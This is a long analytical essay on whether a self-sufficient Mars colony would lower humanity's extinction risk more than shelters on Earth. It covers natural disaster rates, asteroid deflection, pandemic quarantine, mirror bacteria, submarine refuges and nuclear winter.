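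People survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers argue that it nearly wiped out humanity, but *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives several reasons for doubt. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, and most other great apes did not suffer a population crash. However, a short catastrophe followed by a quick recovery might not show up in these records.

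Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that continue for many thousands of years, are a greater threat. Geologists link several of them to mass extinctions. But they unfold slowly, so people would have time to adapt or leave.

### How often such disasters happen

The table shows average intervals between disasters. The figure for the largest asteroids comes from Ord's *The Precipice*, and the others from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

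| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 1 km or more | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid of 5 km or more | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Asteroid of 10 km or more | 150 million years | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 km³ | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
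| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

The two estimates of how often large eruptions occur differ by a factor of about 65. If the higher rate is correct, humans have lived through about a dozen of these eruptions in 200,000 years, which makes it less likely that a typical one would cause extinction.

### What humanity's survival shows

Adding up the known dangers would leave out any that scientists have not discovered. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by working from the length of time that humans have already survived. If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is:

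**P = e^(−μt)**

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be only about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The same formula gives a stricter limit if one is willing to rule out less extreme luck. Solving it for μ gives:

**μ = ln(1/P) / t**

With P = 0.1 and t = 200,000, μ is about 1 in 87,000 per year. At any higher rate, humans would have had less than a 10 percent chance of surviving until now. The table converts these limits into chances per century.

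| Record of survival | Limit if P = 1 in 10 | Limit if P = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

These are upper limits, so the real risk could be much smaller. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks this century is just below the lowest of them.

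Only survivors can do this calculation, so humanity's long record might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. When science arises by chance at a constant rate, correcting for survivorship always raises the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and they would look back on a much shorter history than humanity's.

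The correction fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, such as 195,000 years, because every species that asks the question would then have a long record of survival, however dangerous its past. The researchers find a fixed time implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

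The limits apply only to dangers that have not grown. Modern travel can spread a natural disease faster, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. Unlike early humans, people today depend on farms and long supply lines, but they also have food stores and telescopes.

### Whether a damaged Earth would be worse than Mars

Critics of the lifeboat strategy, including the Weinersmiths, argue that even a ruined Earth would be easier to live on than Mars. The comparison below uses a severe case, subtracting the 26°C of cooling in Brugger's simulation from an average temperature of 15°C.

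| | Earth in a severe impact winter | Mars on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Breathable outside the worst smoke | Mostly carbon dioxide, under 1% of Earth's pressure |
| Average temperature | About −11°C | About −60°C |
| Water | Oceans, rivers and ice | Mostly ice |
| Gravity | Normal | 38% of Earth's |
| Radiation shielding | Thick atmosphere and magnetic field, damaged ozone layer | Very little |
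| Sunlight | Very dim at first | About 43% of Earth's, less in dust storms |

Earth is better in every row except the last, and that exception is temporary. Survivors could also salvage steel, medicines and machinery from empty cities. A cracked seal on Mars can kill someone within minutes, while someone on Earth with a broken heater can put on a coat and look for another heater.

Advocates of a colony can answer that its farms and air systems would already be running on the day of the impact, while people on Earth would have to improvise without sunlight. This is a real advantage, but it comes mostly from preparation. The same lamps, reactors and tunnel farms would work in a shelter on Earth, which would not need to make oxygen. Mars adds distance, which would protect the settlers from the blast, the heat, hungry crowds and any effects of the impact that scientists had failed to predict.

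### Finding and moving asteroids

An asteroid impact is one of the few natural disasters that people may be able to prevent. By August 2025, astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km wide, about 95 percent of the estimated total, and estimated that 50 remained, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). Ord estimates that over 99 percent of those wider than 10 km have been found.

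The long-run chance that an asteroid 1 km or more across will hit Earth is 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have found all but 5.4 percent of these asteroids. If none of the known ones will hit, the chance of an impact this century falls to about 1 in 90,000. NASA describes a widely damaging impact in the next 100 years as highly unlikely.

The search is much less complete for smaller asteroids. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, said the agency had located only about 40 percent of the roughly 25,000 asteroids more than 140 metres wide (The Washington Times, 2026). Asteroids of that size could destroy a city or a region but not humanity. NASA plans to launch a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, in September 2027 to find more of them. Comets, however, often arrive from the outer solar system with very little warning (Universe Today, *The Asteroid Hunter*).

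NASA has also shown that a spacecraft can move an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 its DART probe crashed into Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid, Didymos. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos, and the crash shortened this by 33 minutes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*. Debris thrown off by the crash added to the push. In 2023 Andrew Cheng and colleagues estimated that the total push was 2.2 to 4.9 times what the spacecraft alone would have given, depending on the asteroid's mass.

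The European spacecraft Hera has reached Dimorphos and should narrow that range by measuring the asteroid's mass. Its first findings, released on 25 November 2026, show a crater across the asteroid's whole width. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders are orbiting the pair (IT-Online, *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact*, 2026). Engineers need such measurements because the next asteroid might respond quite differently to an impact.

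DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, according to *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026). If a lone asteroid of the same size received that push along its path around the Sun, the change in speed alone would shift it by about 85 km a year. The push would also change its orbit, which would roughly triple the shift to 255 km a year. At that rate, moving the asteroid by one Earth radius, 6,371 km, would take about 25 years. Larger asteroids are far harder to move, because mass grows with the cube of the width. One 10 km wide has about 290,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same change in speed would take about 290,000 DART impacts. Protecting Earth from an asteroid of that size would probably require nuclear explosives and decades of warning.

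Still, detecting and deflecting asteroids compares well with building a colony. NASA's DART mission cost about $325 million, so the $100 billion that Musk's cargo estimate implies would pay for about 300 such missions. A successful deflection would save everyone on Earth, whereas a colony would save only its own residents and their descendants. But deflection does nothing about eruptions, and someone could use the same skill to aim an asteroid at Earth.

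### The very long run

The Sun is slowly growing brighter. In roughly a billion years it will make Earth too hot for people, and probably dry up the oceans. Unless a future civilisation can shade the planet or move it, humanity will have to leave. This is a sound reason to settle space eventually, but not to hurry, because waiting another thousand years would use up only a millionth of the time available.

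Smaller natural risks set a much earlier deadline than the Sun does. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 per century, the total chance is only 0.1 percent over a thousand years, but it reaches about 10 percent over 100,000 years and 63 percent over a million. Anyone who hopes humanity will last that long has a good reason to want settlements on other worlds at some point. Some advocates fear that later generations will have fewer resources to spare for the project, which would be a reason to start sooner. Whether that happens depends on how people manage Earth, not on the Sun.

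### Disasters that reach both planets

A supernova 30 light years away would expose Earth and Mars to almost exactly the same dose of radiation. Stoner therefore counts a nearby supernova among the disasters against which a colony is useless.

This may be too pessimistic. On Earth, much of the harm would come from losing the ozone layer, which shields crops and plankton from much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. Mars has almost no ozone to lose. Settlers who lived under metres of soil and grew food under lamps might notice little difference indoors, though the radiation could damage equipment on the surface. A gamma-ray burst would pose a similar threat. Only something like vacuum collapse would certainly destroy both planets, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that it happens less than once in a billion years.

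For natural disasters overall, c is close to zero, but p is tiny too. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 for the century, as Ord estimates, and an already independent colony has a 50 percent chance of surviving alone. The colony would then lower the risk of extinction by 0.0001 × 1 × 0.5, or 1 in 20,000. If natural disasters were the only reason to build it, any danger it added would have to be smaller than that. The 1 percent in the earlier example is 200 times that limit.

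## An engineered pandemic, and shelters on Earth as the alternative

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at more than 300 times the risk from all natural disasters combined. A colony that could survive a pandemic would therefore be worth much more than one that only survives asteroids. But distance protects a colony less well from a virus than from an asteroid impact on Earth, because an infected passenger can carry the virus to Mars.

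### What distance does against a pathogen

A flight to Mars takes about six months or more. Most infectious diseases cause symptoms much sooner, so a passenger infected at launch would fall ill on the way. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University, therefore calls spacecraft "natural quarantines" in *The goodness of being multi-planetary* (Practical Ethics).

| Disease | Usual time from infection to illness | Would it show on a six-month flight? |
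|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 1 to 4 days | Yes |
| COVID-19 | 2 to 14 days | Yes, if it causes symptoms |
| Smallpox | 7 to 19 days | Yes |
| Ebola | 2 to 21 days | Yes |
| Rabies | 2 to 3 months, sometimes a year | Usually |
| Tuberculosis | Weeks to decades | Often not |
| HIV, untreated | About 10 years until AIDS | Often not |

One passenger can infect another, so an outbreak may last much longer than a single case. If each person passes the disease on after five days, the disease needs a chain of about 36 infections to survive a flight of 180 days. This is possible on a ship with 100 people, but only if the disease spreads slowly. A very contagious disease would infect the whole ship in a few weeks, and a weakly contagious one would probably die out. In either case, the crew would notice the illness long before landing.

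Ships to Mars also leave rarely. Suppose a new disease spreads unnoticed on Earth for three months, and ships depart during one month in every 26. The chance that the departure month overlaps the unnoticed period is then about 4 in 26, or 15 percent. Even if a ship left during that period, doctors on Earth would discover the disease while the ship was still on its way. A radio warning takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so the colony would know months before the ship arrived. It could keep the passengers in a separate habitat, if it had built one. Otherwise it would have to choose between letting them in and leaving them to die, because they could not turn round and fly home.

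Doctors on Earth could also examine test results, advise the colony's medical staff and send instructions for making a vaccine, though the colony would need the equipment to make it. This help would end if the pandemic killed the doctors, which is the kind of disaster the colony is meant to survive.

The Moon offers much less protection of this kind, since a crew can get there in about three days. Sandberg thinks a lunar habitat would have nearly the same advantages as one on Mars. For quarantine, this is true only if the colony isolates newcomers for weeks or months, which a shelter in Arizona could also do.

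### How a disease could still get in

The most obvious danger is an infection that causes no symptoms for longer than the flight lasts, especially if people can pass it on during that time. A blood test can find HIV in someone who feels healthy, but nobody would have a test for a disease that doctors had not discovered.

Long isolation does not always prevent ordinary illness either. Allen and colleagues (1973) described a British base in Antarctica where six of the twelve men developed colds after 17 weeks without outside contact. The researchers never identified the cause. In December 2021, COVID-19 reached Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station in Antarctica, even though the staff were vaccinated and newcomers had quarantined and taken several tests. About two-thirds of the 25 people there caught it.

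Nobody died at either base, but a deadlier disease could do great harm in a small population that shares its air, kitchens and corridors. COVID-19 infected 712 of about 3,700 people on the cruise ship Diamond Princess in early 2020, and 1,271 of 4,779 crew members on the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt. A colony could do better if it filtered its air and had sections it could seal off, which its builders would want anyway in case of fire or a leak. But it could not send patients to a hospital elsewhere, and the dead might include most of the people who knew how to run the air system. Settlers born on Mars would also have no immunity to many diseases common on Earth, so renewed contact could be dangerous even after the pandemic ended.

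Distance does not protect a colony if someone releases a pathogen inside it. Sandberg points out that people, unlike asteroids, can direct the dangers they create and plan around defences. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would have a reason to include Mars, and might need only one willing settler to release the pathogen there.

Cargo could also carry the disease, because some microbes survive for a long time without a host. A contaminated crate could therefore be a risk even if everyone on the ship was healthy. A pandemic on Earth would also stop shipments to a colony that still relied on them. For engineered pandemics, then, c is lower than for a city on Earth but clearly above zero, and s matters as much as it does for any other disaster.

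### What islands show about quarantine

The best-known test of quarantine by distance took place in the Samoan islands in 1918. On 30 October the steamer Talune left Auckland, where influenza was spreading. It reached Apia, in Western Samoa, on 7 November with sick people on board, and the New Zealand authorities who governed the territory let passengers ashore. About 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population. The voyage lasted about twice as long as influenza's incubation period, but the disease kept spreading on the ship.

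American Samoa lies less than 100 km away. Its governor, the naval officer John Poyer, learned of the pandemic from radio reports and closed the territory to ships. Islanders patrolled the coast to turn boats away. American Samoa recorded no deaths from the pandemic.

The two territories had similar people, climates and distances from New Zealand, but the governor of one acted on a warning and enforced a quarantine for well over a year. A quarantine would be much easier to enforce on Mars, where nobody could land unnoticed. But the Samoan case shows that a short stretch of water can be enough protection when the people behind it are determined to enforce a quarantine.

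*Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) gives more recent figures, comparing COVID-19 deaths across countries and Australian states up to 18 January 2022. The estimated figures are meant to include deaths that governments missed.

| Place | Official deaths per 100,000 | Estimated deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 0.34 | – |
| China | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| New Zealand | 1.08 | 1.47 |
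| Australia | 10.58 | 10.84 |
| Iceland | 12.08 | 18.30 |
| Japan | 14.58 | 56.10 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 228.44 | 339.85 |
| United States | 254.90 | 298.51 |

The official death rate in the United States was more than 200 times New Zealand's. Being an island was neither necessary nor sufficient for a low death rate. Trinidad and Tobago did almost as badly as the United States. Western Australia, which is joined to the rest of Australia by a sparsely populated desert, had only about nine deaths among 2.7 million people. China has land borders with 14 countries, and although some observers doubt its figures, Baum and Adams think its rates were low in any case.

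They distinguish "closed" refuges, which allow no contact with the outside, from "open" ones, which allow some and contain any outbreaks that result. All the successful places in the table were open, and goods kept arriving while scientists elsewhere developed vaccines. Baum and Adams therefore suggest using ordinary countries and states as pandemic refuges instead of outposts underground, underwater or in space. If China came through a catastrophe more or less unharmed, they argue, global civilisation would almost certainly not collapse.

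The same history shows how a refuge can fail once it opens. Western Australia relaxed its border rules in March 2022, after most residents had been vaccinated. China abruptly ended its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, and Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated that 1.87 million excess deaths followed among people over 30 in the next two months. Quarantine had delayed widespread infection, and its value depended on how people used the delay. A colony cut off from a dying Earth would have to produce its own vaccine or stay closed for as long as the pathogen survived.

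COVID-19 is also a weak test of the worst case. It killed a small share of those it infected, and governments could tolerate some cases getting through. With a far deadlier pathogen, people would have a stronger motive to keep the border closed, but a single mistake could end the refuge.

### Mirror bacteria

A pandemic usually ends when the pathogen runs out of people to infect, but "mirror" bacteria, which nobody has yet made, might not need people. Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned of them in December 2024 in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life*.

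Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might also be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it would spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants around the world.

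The scientists thought that making such a bacterium was at least ten years away and would take a large effort. How well it would grow in nature is also uncertain, since much of the food there would have the wrong shape. But the scientists considered the possible harm so severe that nobody should try to make one. Adamala had earlier worked towards a mirror cell herself and gave up that research.

Researchers discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life. Much of the disagreement since then has been about which research to restrict. Single mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and some could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Banning all work on these molecules would give up those benefits, but a ban on only the final step of creating a mirror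 organism might come too late.

Mirror bacteria are the pandemic scenario that most favours leaving Earth. People in a shelter can wait for a virus to die out, but if mirror bacteria had settled permanently in the soil and the sea, the shelter might have to stay sealed for good. The bacteria could get in during any repair outside, or through the water or air supply. The residents could keep the air pressure inside slightly higher than outside, as many laboratories and operating theatres do, so that leaks blow outwards. On Mars, leaks would blow outwards anyway because the atmosphere is so thin, and the ground outside contains no bacteria from Earth except any that the settlers have brought.

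Small yearly risks add up over long periods. A shelter with a 1 percent chance of contamination each year has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 years and a 13 percent chance of lasting 200. A colony that no longer receives ships avoids this danger, but if it has a 1 percent chance of a fatal breakdown each year, its chances of lasting are the same. A shelter on Earth would still be easier to run and repair, provided people could sterilise what they brought in.

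This scenario also places the heaviest demands on the colony. The colony could not live on stored supplies until Earth was safe again, so it would have to be fully self-sufficient. A ship that left before anyone noticed the bacteria could also carry them to Mars, where people and crops would be just as defenceless. Making mirror bacteria would take long, deliberate work, so an agreement not to make them would protect everyone and be far cheaper than a city on Mars.

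### Who would survive on Earth without a colony

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) asks how often a specially built refuge would make the difference between recovery and extinction. To do so, the refuge must survive the disaster, and its residents must be able to do something for the recovery that other survivors cannot. Beckstead concludes that both conditions are rarely met at once.

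Some disasters are "overkill", meaning that the refuge would be lost too. His examples include a hostile AI and an alien invasion. Others are "underkill", because so many people survive elsewhere that the refuge is unnecessary. The range between them is narrow, partly because many people already live or work in places that would serve as refuges:

- Switzerland's communal bunkers have room for its whole population and, according to Beckstead's sources, hold food for about four and a half months.
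- American nuclear submarines carry more than 100 people each and can stay underwater for over 90 days.
- More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live apart from the rest of the world and know how to survive without modern technology.

A pandemic would have to reach all of these groups to kill everyone. Beckstead accepts that someone might design one to do so. He thinks the people in a refuge could plausibly be the sole survivors in only two cases, such a pandemic or a cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lasting radiation), and he considers both unlikely. He sees more value in keeping a well-organised group together with food, tools and the right skills after a social collapse, but expects ordinary biosecurity, nuclear security and food research to do more good.

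His article appeared nine years before the warning about mirror bacteria, and that warning weakens part of his case. An organism that spreads through wild plants and animals might reach isolated peoples without anyone carrying it to them. But such an outbreak would also belong in another of his categories, disasters that damage the environment for so long that a refuge would not help. This is a strong objection to a bunker but a weaker one to a colony on Mars, which does not use Earth's environment.

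### Shelters built for the purpose

In 2014 the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed underground refuges that would be isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. He borrowed the idea from safety engineering. A ship's hull has separate compartments so that one hole does not sink it, whatever caused the hole. Jebari wanted a barrier against extinction that likewise did not depend on predicting the cause. Beckstead doubts that this would work, because he expects unknown disasters to be about as likely as known ones either to kill the people in the refuges too or to leave enough survivors outside them.

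The requirement that people always live in a shelter matters in a pandemic because the first people to enter an empty shelter after the alarm may already be infected.

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, set "surface independence" as the highest standard for refuges. Such a refuge takes nothing from Earth's surface, and may be underground, underwater or in space. It protects its residents from the disaster and from desperate people outside. But it has to make its own food, and chemical synthesis could make it with less energy than growing plants. An underground refuge must also get rid of the heat from its machines and residents, which groundwater, ice or a network of pipes could carry away.

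Baum and colleagues find refuges promising enough to consider seriously. They include refuges in space, and suggest reducing the cost by adding these to missions that governments or companies would pay for anyway. For example, a scientific station on the Moon could also store the seeds, tools and books that survivors would need. This is a sensible way to pay for the early stages, but the people running a research station would have little reason to make it self-sufficient.

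Whole countries could be refuges too. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, ranked 20 island states by their location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, and the others were well behind. A later ranking by researchers in New Zealand used 14 factors and put the same three countries on top, ahead of Japan and Cuba (reported by Newswise). COVID-19 broadly supported the choice of the top three, although Iceland did less well than New Zealand. The speed with which a country could close its border proved decisive, and Boyd and Wilson had warned that they knew little about it.

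An island state already has farms, factories, universities and, in Australia's case, more than 25 million people. Its population easily exceeds the thresholds for a Mars colony, except perhaps those for a complete industrial economy. But it cannot be sealed completely, because birds, insects, wind and sea currents cross its borders.

### Submarines

A nuclear submarine is close to a surface-independent refuge that already exists. It makes its own oxygen and fresh water, can hide, and can run for years on one load of nuclear fuel. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, suggest starting with the American Ohio class, which has a crew of 155. Each boat carries 24 missiles of 59 tonnes, or 1,416 tonnes in all. If the navy replaced the missiles with supplies and each person used 5 kg a day, the stores would last:

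**1,416,000 ÷ (155 × 5) = about 1,827 days, or five years**

Five years is also roughly the longest they think a submarine could go without an overhaul in port. They propose a series of steps, with rough prices.

| Step | People | Time without the surface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra supplies, seeds and more women on existing submarines | About 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million |
| One old submarine rebuilt as a refuge | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
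| One new submarine designed as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| A very large "ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20 billion |
| About ten special submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |

These cost estimates are very uncertain. Turchin and Green say the ark could cost as much as $100 billion, five times the figure in their list. They expect space refuges to start at more than a trillion dollars. They recommend only the first, cheap steps, because the later ones would take decades and new dangers might make them obsolete before they were ready.

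Turchin and Green think Beckstead underestimates the danger from engineered pandemics, because the technology for making them will improve over the next 20 years. They put the chance that submarines would save humanity at only 1 to 10 percent, depending on the disaster. They also expect refuges to fail if the biosphere is badly damaged and does not recover within 10 to 50 years. Mirror bacteria could defeat even a submarine refuge, because the crew eventually has to land.

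### Two authors who changed sides

In 2019 the blog Slate Star Codex held a contest for "adversarial collaborations", in which two people who disagree research a question and write up the answer together. One entry was by Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*. Both wanted sealed settlements that could outlast a catastrophe, but one initially favoured building them in space and the other on Earth.

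The main arguments for building shelters on Earth were cost and safety. When oxygen ran low in Biosphere 2, the managers could pump in more, whereas a colony on Mars would have to solve such problems with whatever it had. William Dempster, the project's chief engineer, told the authors that a life-support system that also had to supply its own energy and outside conditions would be "orders of magnitude more challenging". The authors suggested that the United Nations help fund shelters in different countries, with different designs, so that one mistake would not ruin them all.

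They compared the price of a Mars colony with that of a shelter on Earth, each for 16,000 people, or 4,000 families. For Mars, they scaled down Musk's range of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a city of a million, which gave $1.6 billion to $160 billion. For Earth, they based their estimate on a very large office building and got about $1 billion, or $250,000 per family.

Both figures leave out part of the cost of a working refuge. The first covers only transport, and it assumes that a settlement with 1.6 percent of the people needs only 1.6 percent of the cargo, though a small colony still needs a whole reactor and a whole medical factory. The second is almost exactly the cost of the office building, so it leaves out most of the food, power and air systems that would make the building a refuge. The real difference is probably larger than the lower Mars figure suggests, because both places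 would need those systems and they are easier to deliver to Arizona.

By the end, the advocate of space had agreed that people should first build successful shelters on Earth, and the advocate of Earth had conceded that a Mars colony would be much harder to abandon than a shelter. A government can close a shelter whenever it loses interest, but bringing thousands of colonists home from Mars would take several years and cost billions of dollars. The advocate of Earth considered this point strong enough to settle the debate.

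Being harder to close than a shelter is a real advantage for a colony, but it does not settle the debate. A government can end the project by cutting off supplies, and a colony that is not yet self-sufficient will then die. The argument relies on voters being unwilling to let that happen, which makes the settlers something like hostages. It also leaves out the paper's own plan for many shelters. If each shelter has a 3 percent chance of closing in any year, a single one has only about a 22 percent chance of staying open for 50 years. With a dozen in different countries, the chance that at least one stays open is about 95 percent, as long as the countries decide independently. The chance would be lower if a long period without disasters made all of them lose interest together.

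Sandberg reached a similar position on cost. Replying to an article in *The Economist* that called it ignoble to hide from extinction on another planet, he compared the settlers to Japanese villagers who move uphill, above the stones that mark past tsunamis. He thought shelters on Earth would cost much less than settling Mars and would protect against some of the same threats. Mars offers quarantine and distance, and a refuge may help against dangers nobody has thought of. He concluded that space refuges were "not crazy", but that it was unclear whether they were the best use of the money.

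He also estimated that a second settled world would at least halve the total risk, not counting disasters that strike both worlds. On Ord's figures, those disasters account for too much of the risk to exclude, because they include nearly all of the risk from AI.

### When a colony would do better

The strongest practical argument for space is that outsiders could reach a shelter on Earth and bring a disease in with them. Commenters on the 2019 essay pointed out that crowds would come to a shelter during a slow catastrophe, and that even if its location were secret, a head of state might arrive with soldiers. Secrecy, remote sites and submarines reduce this risk, but none of them protects as well as a six-month flight that most people could not make.

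One commenter, John Schilling, argued that a refuge on Earth would need to enforce the isolation that Mars imposes. Nick D and Rob S wanted residents to come and go in safe times and to lock the doors only when a threat appeared. This might work for an asteroid with years of warning, but an infection without symptoms could already be inside when the doors closed. A pandemic shelter would need to keep at least one group always in quarantine and have newcomers wait several months in a separate building. This would be tedious and expensive, but far less so than a flight to Mars.

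The table compares a well-run refuge on Earth with a colony on Mars that can already live alone.

| Disaster | Refuge on Earth | Independent colony on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or volcanic winter | Nearly as good, if it is far from the impact and has enough food | Good |
| Pandemic that dies out within a few years | Nearly as good, if it is already in quarantine | Good |
| Infection that stays silent for years | Poor | Poor, unless no recent ship carried it |
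| Deliberate release inside | Poor | Poor |
| Attack by desperate survivors | Depends on secrecy and defences | Good |
| Mirror bacteria throughout the biosphere | Poor over the long term | Better, if the bacteria have not arrived |

An existing shelter also reduces the value of a colony, because the colony then matters only when the shelter fails. If r is the chance that refuges on Earth save humanity, and their failures are independent of the colony's, the risk that a colony removes is:

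**p × (1 − r) × (1 − c) × s**

Suppose the chance of a pandemic that would kill everyone outside a refuge is 1 percent, and take c = 30 percent and s = 50 percent as before. Without any refuges on Earth, the colony would lower the risk of extinction by 0.35 percentage points. If refuges on Earth worked in 80 percent of cases, it would lower the risk by only 0.07 points. Against mirror bacteria, refuges on Earth might work in 10 percent of cases, and the colony would lower the risk by about 0.32 points for the same 1 percent chance of such a pandemic. But s would have to be 50 percent without any hope of returning to Earth, and no one has shown how a colony could achieve that.

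## Nuclear war, and war between worlds

Halle had nuclear war in mind when he argued for space colonies in 1980. Ord considers such a war much less likely to end humanity's future than an engineered pandemic. A colony may not protect against war, however, because attackers could target it too, and the settlers could start a war themselves.

### A nuclear war on Earth

Hunger would kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out, and the soot would dim the Sun for years. Climate, crop and fishery models from 2022 produced the estimates below. They assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to animals. (The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.)

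| War | Soot | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 50 kilotons | 27 million tonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
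| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the models, even the largest nuclear war leaves food for about 1.4 billion of 6.7 billion people. Farmland cools by up to 15°C, and harvests of the main crops fall by about 90 percent within three or four years. But Australia can still grow wheat, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. Boyd and Wilson ranked the same two countries highest as refuges from a pandemic.

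The models leave out fuel and fertiliser shortages, which would make the famine worse. They also leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little sunlight, which would ease it. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes research on such "resilient foods" and recommends field trials in simulated nuclear-winter conditions.

Scientists also disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. Researchers at American nuclear weapons laboratories doubt that a war would cool the climate severely, while most university researchers expect that it would. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) links these positions to the institutions' interests. If soot from enemy cities ruined the attacker's own harvests, a first strike would be suicidal even if nobody fired back, and the laboratories design the weapons for such a strike. This may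 explain why the laboratories stress the uncertainties, but it does not show how much soot a burning city produces. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how ecosystems and people would respond. A United Nations panel plans to publish a study in 2027.

The table uses figures from the pessimistic side of this dispute, and even these fall far short of extinction. In Beckstead's terms, a nuclear war is "underkill". A colony of a million people could not feed the survivors on Earth, and they would still have their own libraries, seeds and factories.

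Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent. Even if all of that were risk of extinction, a colony that the war never reached and that had a 50 percent chance of surviving alone would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points. The benefit could grow if governments built far larger arsenals or combined nuclear with biological weapons.

### Whether the colony would stay out of the war

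The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, so other governments would see a SpaceX city as American. SpaceX already launches satellites for the American military. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that commercial satellites used in the war in Ukraine could become a legitimate target. A colony that relayed military signals might receive the same warning.

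Distance would still help protect a Mars colony. In the 2022 models, a war lasts one week, but a missile would take about six months to reach Mars. Ships can leave without using much more fuel during only about one month in 26, so a week-long war would overlap a departure period in about 5 percent of cases. By the time a missile arrived, the government that sent it might no longer exist. An attack on Mars would therefore need planning, or weapons already in place. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on other worlds, but a government preparing for nuclear war might ignore it. Distance protects the Moon less, because a missile could leave in almost any week and arrive in three days.

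If attacked, the colony would be very easy to destroy. A few warheads could kill everyone in a pressurised city, and so could a saboteur in its air plant. A war could also kill the settlers without any attack on the colony, if it destroyed launch sites that the colony depended on.

Settlers might also bring Earth's quarrels with them. The Space Review contrasts two political models for Mars, one based on individual consent and the other on central command. If two rival powers each built a town there, a war on Earth could spread to Mars even if no missile travelled between the planets. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that even settlements safe from physical attack could receive dangerous ideologies by radio.

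For a war fought only on Earth, c is probably low for Mars and considerably higher for the Moon. These estimates do not apply to a war in which the colony is one of the sides.

### Deudney's case against expansion

Deudney thinks that the machines needed to settle space would also be devastating weapons. In Roy's summary of *Dark Skies*, engines that move asteroids could be used to send them into Earth, and the energy needed to make a dead planet habitable could sterilise a living one. A country that controlled Earth's orbit could strike any point on the ground within minutes and dictate terms to all the others.

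Deudney also expects settlements to become oppressive. One unstable person could kill everyone in a sealed habitat, so its rulers would need to watch the residents closely. Isolated settlements might fight one another, as the Greek city-states did, and over time their people might become separate species. He supports satellites that protect the environment or reduce the danger of nuclear war, but wants to prohibit colonies.

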